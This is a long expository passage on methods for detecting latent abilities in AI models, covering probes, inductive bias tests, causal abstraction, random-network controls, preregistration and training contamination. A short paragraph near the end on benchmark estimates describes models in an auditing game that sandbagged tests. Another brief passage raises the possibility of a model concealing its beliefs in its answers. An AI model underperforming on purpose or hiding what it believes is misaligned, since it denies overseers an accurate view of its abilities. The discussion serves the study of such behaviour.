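Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found an exception. They trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every answer right by checking the nesting or by counting. To find out which rule a model had learned, they tested it on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but closes one that was never opened.

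The researchers tried to predict whether each model would follow the nesting rule on new strings by examining its attention heads on familiar strings only. In some models, at least one head gave clearly different amounts of attention to positions where more brackets had closed than opened. These models usually followed the rule on the new strings. The pattern held within both the two-layer and three-layer models, so model size alone did not explain it.

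The models may use these heads to check the nesting. If so, disrupting the heads should make the models worse at applying the nesting rule. To test this, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, which removed the pattern. Models with one type of head did get worse, but models with another type got better, even though both types were equally good signs that a model followed the rule. The second type was apparently making the models less accurate. It may be a by-product of learning to check the nesting, or it may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

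A second experiment, on 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions, also found an internal feature that predicted behaviour without causing it. Given "The dog that can bark will run", a model that understands the sentence's structure moves "will" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb moves "can". Both rules gave the same question in the training examples. Attention heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, but removing their attention pattern barely changed the model's behaviour.

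A trace can therefore be good evidence of an ability without being part of the mechanism that produces it. But Li and colleagues could establish that the attention heads they studied were a reliable sign only because they had hundreds of models and could check which rule each one followed. Someone studying a single large model usually doesn't have a set of models to compare. Intervening on that model can provide evidence that a correlation cannot, if the result is specific enough.

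An intervention that has little effect is harder to interpret. In the bracket models, evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but are unreliable on others. A researcher who removed a mechanism and tested only familiar strings might wrongly conclude that the model did not need it.

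Predictions about more advanced reasoning are still at an early stage. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition using olympiad-level mathematics problems that a model has already solved. Competitors have to predict, partly from the model's internal activity, whether it would fail on most altered versions of a problem. On an eight-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, the organisers' probe was right up to 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's lead over guessing is barely larger than its margin of error of 7.5 percentage points. Both methods are simple baselines for competitors to improve on, and neither uses a hypothesis about the steps the model took to solve the problem.

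## Whether an ability carries over to new tasks

A model that has learned the structure behind its training data should be able to use that structure on a task its training did not include, much as a driver who knows a town's layout, rather than just one memorised route, can find another way when a road closes. Success on the new task (transfer) is therefore evidence of the ability. The evidence is weaker if the training covered similar tasks, because the success may then reflect how the model was fitted to those tasks (accommodation).

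### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for transfer by giving a model a few examples of a new task and looking at how it continues. A few examples always allow several continuations. For instance, 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. A tendency to prefer some continuations over others is an inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe, although, unlike other probes, it doesn't read a model's internal activity.

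The method needs a supposed world model, made up of the possible states of some situation and a rule for working out the state from the input. In the simplest case, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move left, move right or stay put. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the square where the counter ends up. Two quite different lists can lead to the same square.

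The researchers first train a model to predict the next move in such lists. Then they label each square 0 or 1 at random, so the model can't have learned the labels earlier. They give every list the label of its final square and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled lists. A model that keeps track of the counter should give the same label to any two new lists that end on the same square. It should also often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. Without this second requirement, a model that always answers 0 would pass. The researchers repeat this with 100 random labellings and score the model on both requirements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

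All the models tested predicted a legal move every time, which is easy because staying put is always legal. Their results differed more on the new labels. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of its input, scored 0.78 for treating the same square alike and 0.92 for telling squares apart. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, scored only 0.48 and 0.68.

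### Forecasting planets without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers forecast their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that forecasts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

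Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

These forecasts are hardly evidence for Newton's law, because a model that had learned only Kepler's ellipses could make them too. Forces are a better test. According to Newton, the force between a sun and a planet is

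F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already used this law should need few examples to learn to output the force.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on forces in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of predictions, the program produced a formula in which the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, and none of these matched Newton's law either.

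To check that the data were sufficient, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar labelled examples. The formula search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

This comparison somewhat favours the simple method. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer couldn't have worked out the mass from the planet's path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the orbits. The search still found a wrong formula, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

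Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because the samples were random draws from one test set and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. If the predictions follow no simple law, a formula search will fit the noise in each sample and find a different formula each time.

### What a failure to transfer leaves open

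Vafa and colleagues tested models trained on the board game Othello and found that the models' top-ranked moves were legal more than 99% of the time. But when the probe used the board position as the state, the transformer scored 0.62 for telling boards apart, lower than the 0.84 scored by the same kind of network without Othello training.

The Othello models tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. This makes sense because predicting the next move doesn't require telling such boards apart. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, which is the kind of error researchers look for in signature testing.

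The same models did transfer some of what they had learned. After fine-tuning, the Othello transformer identified which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier Othello training. So its knowledge of the board was useful, even though it did not generalise by board from only 100 arbitrarily labelled examples. The probe measures which structure a model tends to use first, so a poor score for one structure doesn't establish that the model lacks it.

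The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked it to fill in the remaining values without telling it that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law when asked. Even a model that has the relevant knowledge is evidently quite likely to fail this test, so failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

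### Changing the model's built-in assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined whether the failure on orbits came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up their model. That model split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it began training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues could read the coordinates from the trained model's representations of the bins with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit read this way looked like a fuzzy cloud. A model that can't place two bodies precisely will have trouble working out the distance between them, let alone the force.

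Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the models predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly away. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the models learned to correct for errors.

The forecasts became accurate, but the models still seemed to predict as Kepler did, from the ellipse of the orbit. When a model could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the model's activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

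It is easy to see why two positions might favour forces. Without any force, a planet would move exactly as far in the next step as it did in the last one, and gravity adds a correction:

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so calculating the force is a direct way to forecast the next position.

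A transformer can apparently learn something close to Newton's law under the right conditions. But Liu and colleagues taught this to new models, which gives no reason to think that the original model had the law as a latent capability. The models with 100 past positions also made better long-range forecasts than the Newtonian ones, so training a model to forecast accurately would not, by itself, move it towards Newton's law.

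The evidence for the Newtonian model also comes only from probes, which might find the force even if the model does not use it. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration from an accurate forecast and the last two positions by adding and subtracting, which is the kind of calculation these probes perform. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to predict forces, so we don't know whether the Newtonian one would pass the original test.

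The inductive bias probe tests only the world model that the researcher specifies. A model that fits ellipses has learned some real astronomy and might transfer well to questions about the size of an orbit. It could still fail the force test, which would be evidence that it hasn't learned Newton's law but wouldn't rule out other kinds of structure.

### Learning which sources to trust

Some abilities are hard to see in a model's answers because they affect how it learns. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, describes two abilities that models acquire in standard training, although nobody trains for them specifically. One is learning more from statements that appear to come from a reliable source.

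In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for this mainly in Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training examples defined an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and others answered a question about one, such as what xyz did (queen). Every definition began with one of two random six-character tags, A or B.

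In the first stage of training, definitions with tag A always agreed with the answers and definitions with tag B never did. If the model can combine information from separate examples, a tag-A definition of an alias should help it answer new questions about that alias. Compared with aliases that had no definition, the model did better on aliases with a tag-A definition and slightly worse on those with a tag-B definition.

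In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with tag A and some with tag B. Without questions, nothing in this training rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. But if the first stage had changed how the model learns, it should learn more from the definitions with tag A. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the tag A aliases more accurately than questions about the tag B aliases. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new random tags, and it was larger when the model was asked directly for the person's name.

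This is good evidence, because the model had no reason to favour either tag before the first stage. The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When the tags were unrelated to whether first-stage definitions were correct, the model favoured neither. When 95% of tag A's definitions were correct and 95% of tag B's were wrong, the model absorbed tag A's false definitions more than tag B's true ones.

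When asked for a person's name, the model unexpectedly did better on aliases defined with a new tag than on those defined with tag A. Learning to discount tag B would explain why the new tag did better than B, but not why it did better than A, and the researchers are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, tag A did better than the new tag.

The difference seems to arise during learning. Even before the second stage, the weight changes that a tag-A definition would cause were more similar to those that the matching questions and answers would cause, so training on the definition would also tend to improve the answers. The model probably doesn't retrieve the tag when it answers. Probes trained on its activity during a question could not predict which tag the definition had carried.

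The other ability in the thesis is tracking when the model learned something. After a model was fine-tuned on several sets of facts in turn, probes could distinguish facts learned in early stages from those learned in late stages with about 90% accuracy. With further fine-tuning, models could themselves report the stage in which they learned a fact. This ability might help a model detect that someone has modified it.

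### Inferring a belief from some answers and predicting others

If a model has a view of how likely something is, that view should affect its bets and decisions as well as its stated probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all three.

The test used 500 cases from each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, the models estimated how probable the event was in response to three different prompts and made a decision in response to thirteen others.

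Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the model could accept a bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. If p is the probability of the event, accepting gains points on average when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/3. In another prompt, the instruction was to act if the probability was above 33%. In a third, a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A consistent, risk-neutral model would make the same choice each time.

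Smolin and Wilder assume a simple relationship between the belief, z, and each decision:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

They estimate a and b for each prompt from some of the cases and require b to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Without restrictions like this, one number could encode every possible pattern of answers.

For new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a version of AUROC that also works for graded answers. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate for a type of decision, such as bets, or even a whole field that had been left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models often needed a higher probability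 to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent instruction.

The models could have behaved this way without a belief stored in their weights, because every prompt contained the full case and a model could assess it afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about each case several times, and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities within a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had followed, so the models largely formed their beliefs while reasoning.

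The method also assumes that the model answers honestly. If a model consistently understated a probability and made its decisions to match, the inferred belief would be too low as well. The method would reveal this concealment only if some of the model's answers were inconsistent with the rest.

### Estimating an ability from many benchmarks

Psychologists have long used sets of answers to infer things they cannot measure directly, such as intelligence or openness to experience. They call these things constructs, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Scores on a mathematics benchmark may reflect mathematical ability, but they can also depend on the format, mistakes in the answer key, or whether the questions leaked into the training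 data.

If two benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The two sets of scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

A latent factor model turns this reasoning into a formula. With two abilities, it would be

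score on a test = w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ + error

The weights w₁ and w₂, which psychologists call loadings, measure how much the test depends on each ability. The error term covers quirks of the individual test, such as confusing instructions. Only the scores are known, so a computer program looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests.

Kearns fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 open AI models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. In a standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the task sets had in common. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size, which accounted for nearly half of the differences between the AI models on it. Ilić and Gignac had named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability" in 2024.

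Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model, which takes size into account and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variation, so no single factor dominated. Kearns attributes much of this result to including size. However, a version with the curve but without size had almost the same factors, at 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to be the main reason for the result.

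Kearns then tested how well the estimated abilities predicted scores that were not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 task sets, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the omitted set, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws (an existing method without an error term), and 3.56 for a prediction based on size alone.

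Benchmark scores therefore seem to provide information about a model's abilities that its size does not. The evidence that Kearns's method is better than the existing one is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70% of it came from a single task set. The 4,395 models are also not fully independent, because public leaderboards contain many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard to 591, partly for that reason.

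Estimates like these could help researchers decide where to look for hidden abilities. If a model's other scores suggest that it should get 70% on a test and it gets 30%, it may have an ability that the test didn't reveal, or it may have a gap in its training. In the AI Security Institute's auditing game, Oak sandbagged only on hacking, so a model like it might score noticeably below its estimate there. Cedar sandbagged on many tests and would be harder to catch, because its low scores would also lower the estimate of what it could do.

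## Explanations adjusted until they fit

Researchers set a probe's adjustable numbers by training it on examples of the information they hope to find. Many methods of matching a model's internal activity to an explanation work the same way. If such a tool has enough adjustable parts, it can succeed even on a model that lacks the ability. Its success is then weak evidence for the ability, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

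### When a probe learns the task itself

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She records the model's internal activity at each word of a text, trains a probe on words a linguist labelled, and finds that the probe labels 95% of the words in a new text correctly. But the activity at a word usually contains information about which word it is, so the probe may have memorised that "river" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. In that case the probe's knowledge of grammar came from the linguist's labels, and the model may not distinguish nouns from verbs.

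To check, she can flip a coin to label each word in the dictionary and use the same label wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these labels in its own training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Jin and Rinard note in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) that on some tasks probes have predicted random labels about as accurately as real ones. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore the informative measure.

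Another control changes the model's training text. Suppose a model trains on records of a board game, and a probe reads the positions of the pieces from the model's activity with 85% accuracy. A researcher then trains a second model on the same games with each game's moves shuffled. If a probe scores 80% on this second model, most of the original accuracy came from information about which moves occurred, and only about five points depended on following the game.

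Researchers also limit the power of the probe, usually by making it linear, which means that it can only multiply the model's internal numbers by fixed weights and add them up. A linear probe has less room to memorise, so it gives fewer false alarms. But models seem to store some information in more complicated ways, so a linear probe would also miss some abilities.

Jin and Rinard trained the same kind of probe to find two different things in a model with 350 million weights. The model had learned from short programs for steering a robot around a grid. Each training example contained the grid before and after the program ran, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. They trained one probe to read the in-between grids from the model's activity, and another to read the grids that would have resulted if the commands had meant something else, such as "turn left" turning the robot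 right. If the alternative grids are at least as easy for a probe to learn, any advantage for the real grids must come from the model's own training. Jin and Rinard concluded that the model did represent the in-between grids, even for new sequences of commands.

This control is hard to apply to ordinary language because it requires an alternative meaning that the text could have had. Jin and Rinard point out that nobody knows what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

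### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who checks 1,000 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 to pass by luck.

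*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of BERT, an older language model from Google. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

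The test behind this comparison is simple:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore takes little enough compute to run even on large models.

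Random networks do well because they scramble their input without erasing it. Their activity still contains information about whether a review included the word "awful", and the probe can learn from its labels that "awful" indicates a negative review. When the researchers repeated the experiment with parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may contain just as much information about grammar, but a probe could get most of it from the words alone.

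A third experiment searched Pythia-160M, a small open model, for the latitude and longitude of places. The numbers that represent each word, before any layer has processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The model's real layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. So the layers add some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

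Beating a random network is still a low bar compared with beating a trained model that is known to lack the ability.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions seem to avoid the problem because they test what a model does with its information. In the most ambitious version, researchers try to match a model's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory of such matches, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model actually works.

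For example, a model might have to complete a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The answer is "Juana". An algorithm could find this answer by checking whether the first or the second name is repeated, and then outputting the other one. If the model works this way, some part of its activity should represent the result of that check. A researcher can replace this part with the corresponding part from a text in which the first name is repeated. The model should then answer "Kristi". The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of texts and counts how often the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model.

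The right part to swap is hard to find because the result of a step is usually spread over many internal numbers. Researchers therefore train a map that rearranges the activity so that a few of the rearranged numbers hold the result. They adjust the map until the swaps produce the predicted answers, so the explanation fits partly because the map was trained to make it fit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the map can be as complicated as one likes, it can match any algorithm to any network, given five assumptions:

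- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable.
- Every layer has some possible state that leads to each answer.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, although some networks violate the second or third. The proof works because every input has its own internal state. A complicated enough map can identify the input from that state, assign it the value the algorithm would compute, and produce a new state that leads to the required answer. The map itself then performs the algorithm's computation, so the match provides no information about how the network operates. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

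In practice, the match succeeded even when the last assumption was false. Among Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights, only those with at least 160 million ever learned the task with the two names. But with a complicated map, the swaps worked essentially every time in models of all these sizes with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

Restricting the map makes the method informative again. The proof does not apply to linear maps, which can only do something like rotating the activity. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more successful during training roughly as the model learned the task. But using only linear maps assumes that the model stores its information linearly, and some models apparently don't. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to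 decide how complicated a map should be. Researchers argued over the same question about probes for years without settling it.

Testing the map on new cases also helps. The complicated map did badly when the test texts contained names absent from its training, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. This objection applies less to the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues labelled the model's features before testing them.

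Even without an overly flexible map, several explanations can fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. The network still works with B fixed at 0, which suggests that A produces the output, but it also works with A fixed at 0, which suggests that B does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since these two are equally simple. It does help to set either component to 1 when the input is 0, because this changes the output to 1 and so shows that both components matter.

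An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks right but doesn't reflect how the model computes its output. Some interventions create one by activating a route through the network that the model does not normally use. The output then changes as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A large model can have millions of features, far too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model write an explanation of each feature and another score the explanation. In one common method, the scorer is given snippets of text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on tokens where the feature was active in some snippets and on random tokens in the others.

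Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a high score on this test is possible without the explanation. On 500 features of GPT-2, the language models that did the scoring had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. But the program had put more marks on the random snippets, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 on the others. A rule that only counted marks, given the number on each random snippet, scored 0.969.

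The scorers may not have used this shortcut. When Chen put matching marks on both kinds of snippet, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, barely changed. A high score on the original snippets is still weak evidence for an explanation, because a rule could get one without any explanation. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation. A scorer should also do badly when given the explanation of a different feature.

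Published comparisons between features might still be right even if the scores mean little. Chen tested whether a related shortcut, based on the position of the most active token, changed how features ranked, and found no evidence that it did. But the test also missed such a shortcut in all 200 trials in which Chen planted one in about half of the features.

Agreement with human experts can also be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments on the components of smaller models and explain what each component does. Its explanations agreed fairly well with those in six published analyses. But Claude could recite one of the analyses from memory, including the numbers of the attention heads, and could guess much of another. To test whether Claude was using its experiments, the researchers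 mixed random noise into the results. Its accuracy on the memorised analysis dropped substantially only when noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. Claude evidently used the results to some extent, but it is hard to say how much.

The experts were also sometimes wrong. One analysis had labelled an attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider sample of 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore suggest a check that does not depend on expert labels. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the heads in groups that experts had identified were more interchangeable than those in random groups in all five tasks tested.

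### Writing the prediction down first

These problems matter more if people rely on explanations to decide whether a model is safe to use, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes they should be able to. Two models can have the same benchmark score even though one solves the tasks soundly and the other uses a shortcut that will fail later. A good explanation would tell them apart. The paper requires such an explanation to be falsifiable by a test, reproducible by other researchers, and able to predict something new. It rates four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and finds that none clearly meets all three conditions and that attention visualizations fail every one.

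Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about AI research in general. Researchers describe in great detail how a model behaves after training but rarely say beforehand what they expect it to do. The main exception is loss, which developers can forecast quite well from the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

The simplest remedy is preregistration, especially if the researcher specifies which result would count as a failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues for setting numerical thresholds in advance. If a claim misses its threshold, nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one that the data support.

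In a small project from 2026, for example, the author proposed that a model encodes a fact about the world behind its data if and only if it needs that fact to predict the next token. The project covered seven domains, including the game of Othello, music by Bach, street routes and aircraft flights. For two of them, mazes and web server logs, the author published numerical predictions before training the models.

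To predict the next step through a maze, a model needs to know the current position and the goal, but not where the path began, so the rule implied that the model would not encode the starting position. The author predicted that a probe for it would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15, so the prediction failed. The author then revised the rule, suggesting that models might also carry forward information that appears at a distinctive place in the input, whether or not they need it, but not compute unnecessary facts.

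The server logs tested both halves of the revised rule. As predicted, the model encoded the size of the first response in a session. But it also encoded a running count of large responses, which it did not need and would have had to compute. The difference from an untrained model was 0.29, and still 0.22 after the author allowed for the count's tendency to rise during a session. So the second prediction failed as well. The results still supported the idea that models carry information forward, but only the logs tested it as a prediction, since the author had proposed it to explain the maze results.

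Without the published thresholds, someone could easily have described 0.15 as close enough to zero, or presented the revised rule as the original one. Reporting every result has a similar benefit. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models give emotional support. They preregistered hypotheses and committed to reporting the result of every test, including the failures. An earlier comparison between different models had suggested that reasoning before answering made models worse at knowing when not to give advice. When the researchers switched reasoning on and off within each of 11 models, reasoning made none of them significantly worse, so they withdrew the claim.

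Preregistration also prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a language model represents a choice before making it. A probe had to pick the right one of six candidates in both halves of a pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of cases, while chance would give about 2.8% (1 in 36). The researchers had committed in advance to beating four baselines. The probe beat only one, which scored zero, and one of the other three scored 19.5%. Without that commitment, the researchers could have reported only the baseline the probe beat.

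### What preregistration leaves open

Registering a prediction does not raise its likelihood ratio. If a researcher had registered the prediction that a probe on BERT would beat guessing on the film reviews, it would have been correct, but it would also have held for a network with random weights. Preregistration also does not help if developers have trained the model to produce the predicted behavior.

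Readers also can't always tell when a study's decisions were made. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle questions that nobody can answer, sorts its decisions into three groups: those made before any of the data existed, those made after seeing other data but before seeing the relevant data, and those made after seeing the results. It places one threshold, of plus or minus five percentage points, in the last group. A reader who knew only that the study was preregistered might have assumed that the preregistration covered every decision.

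Outsiders also need to be able to check the record. Huang, Liu and colleagues promise to release their data and full audit trail when they publish, but until then readers cannot check their account. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of language and vision models, provides a public archive of its plans and lists every registered prediction with its outcome, although ten of the files are not yet public. Even a complete public record covers only registered studies, and some of its successes will be unlikely predictions that came true by chance.

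### The case for exploring first

Some good research could not have started with a registered prediction, because nobody can predict a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's researchers, for example, expected to find no planning in Claude but found that it planned its rhymes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands on evidence, because that work is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

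Critics reply that much of the field never gets beyond this stage. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* repeats a 2020 complaint by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos that pictures of a network's components often help researchers develop intuitions without leading to any claim that could turn out to be wrong. The criticism seems fair when researchers stop at intuitions, but it isn't a reason to avoid looking at the pictures.

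In Chen's work on scoring, the counting rule that scored 0.969 was given the number of marks in the random snippets, which might seem unfair. While exploring the data, Chen found another rule that worked out the answers from the unlabelled marks alone and scored 0.905. Chen had chosen this rule after seeing the results, so it might have been overfitted. Chen therefore stopped changing the rule, registered a test on 500 features not used in the search, and ran the rule once more. It scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

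## Models trained on the behaviour a test predicts

Recording a prediction before a test stops the researcher from adjusting her hypothesis to fit the model's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that the model was trained on the behaviour she predicts.

In the invented example, the trace appeared with probability 0.9 in models with the ability and 0.05 in models without it. The likelihood ratio was 18, and seeing the trace raised the researcher's probability that the model had the ability from 0.2 to about 0.82. Suppose training makes the trace likely even without the ability, with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.05. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and seeing the trace raises her probability only from 0.2 to about 0.22. Out of 1,000 such models, 180 of the 200 with the ability would show the trace, but so would 640 of the 800 without it.

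Tuning to the trace is any training that selects a model for showing the predicted behaviour, whether or not it has the ability. It can happen unintentionally, and the researcher often can't tell whether it has. Even a modest suspicion of tuning weakens the evidence. If she thinks that one in ten of the models without the ability were tuned this way, the trace appears in models without the ability with an average probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is then 7.2, and seeing the trace raises her probability that the model has the ability to 0.64 instead of 0.82.

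Tuning can happen in three ways. The training data may contain the test's answers, the training data may describe how a system with the ability behaves, or the developer may train the model on the test itself or on similar tests.

### Leaked answers and random rewards

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people post benchmark questions with worked solutions. A model trained on these pages may answer the questions from memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it has made one surprising finding about latent capabilities harder to interpret.

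In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded correct answers, its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points from about 49%. When they instead gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was right, the score still rose by 21.4 points. When they rewarded only answers that matched an incorrect label, it rose by 24.1 points.

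Rewards decided by a coin flip contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot teach mathematics. Shao and colleagues took the result as evidence that this kind of training triggers reasoning abilities a model already has. The argument looks strong, because fast improvement from very little information is a sign of a latent capability.

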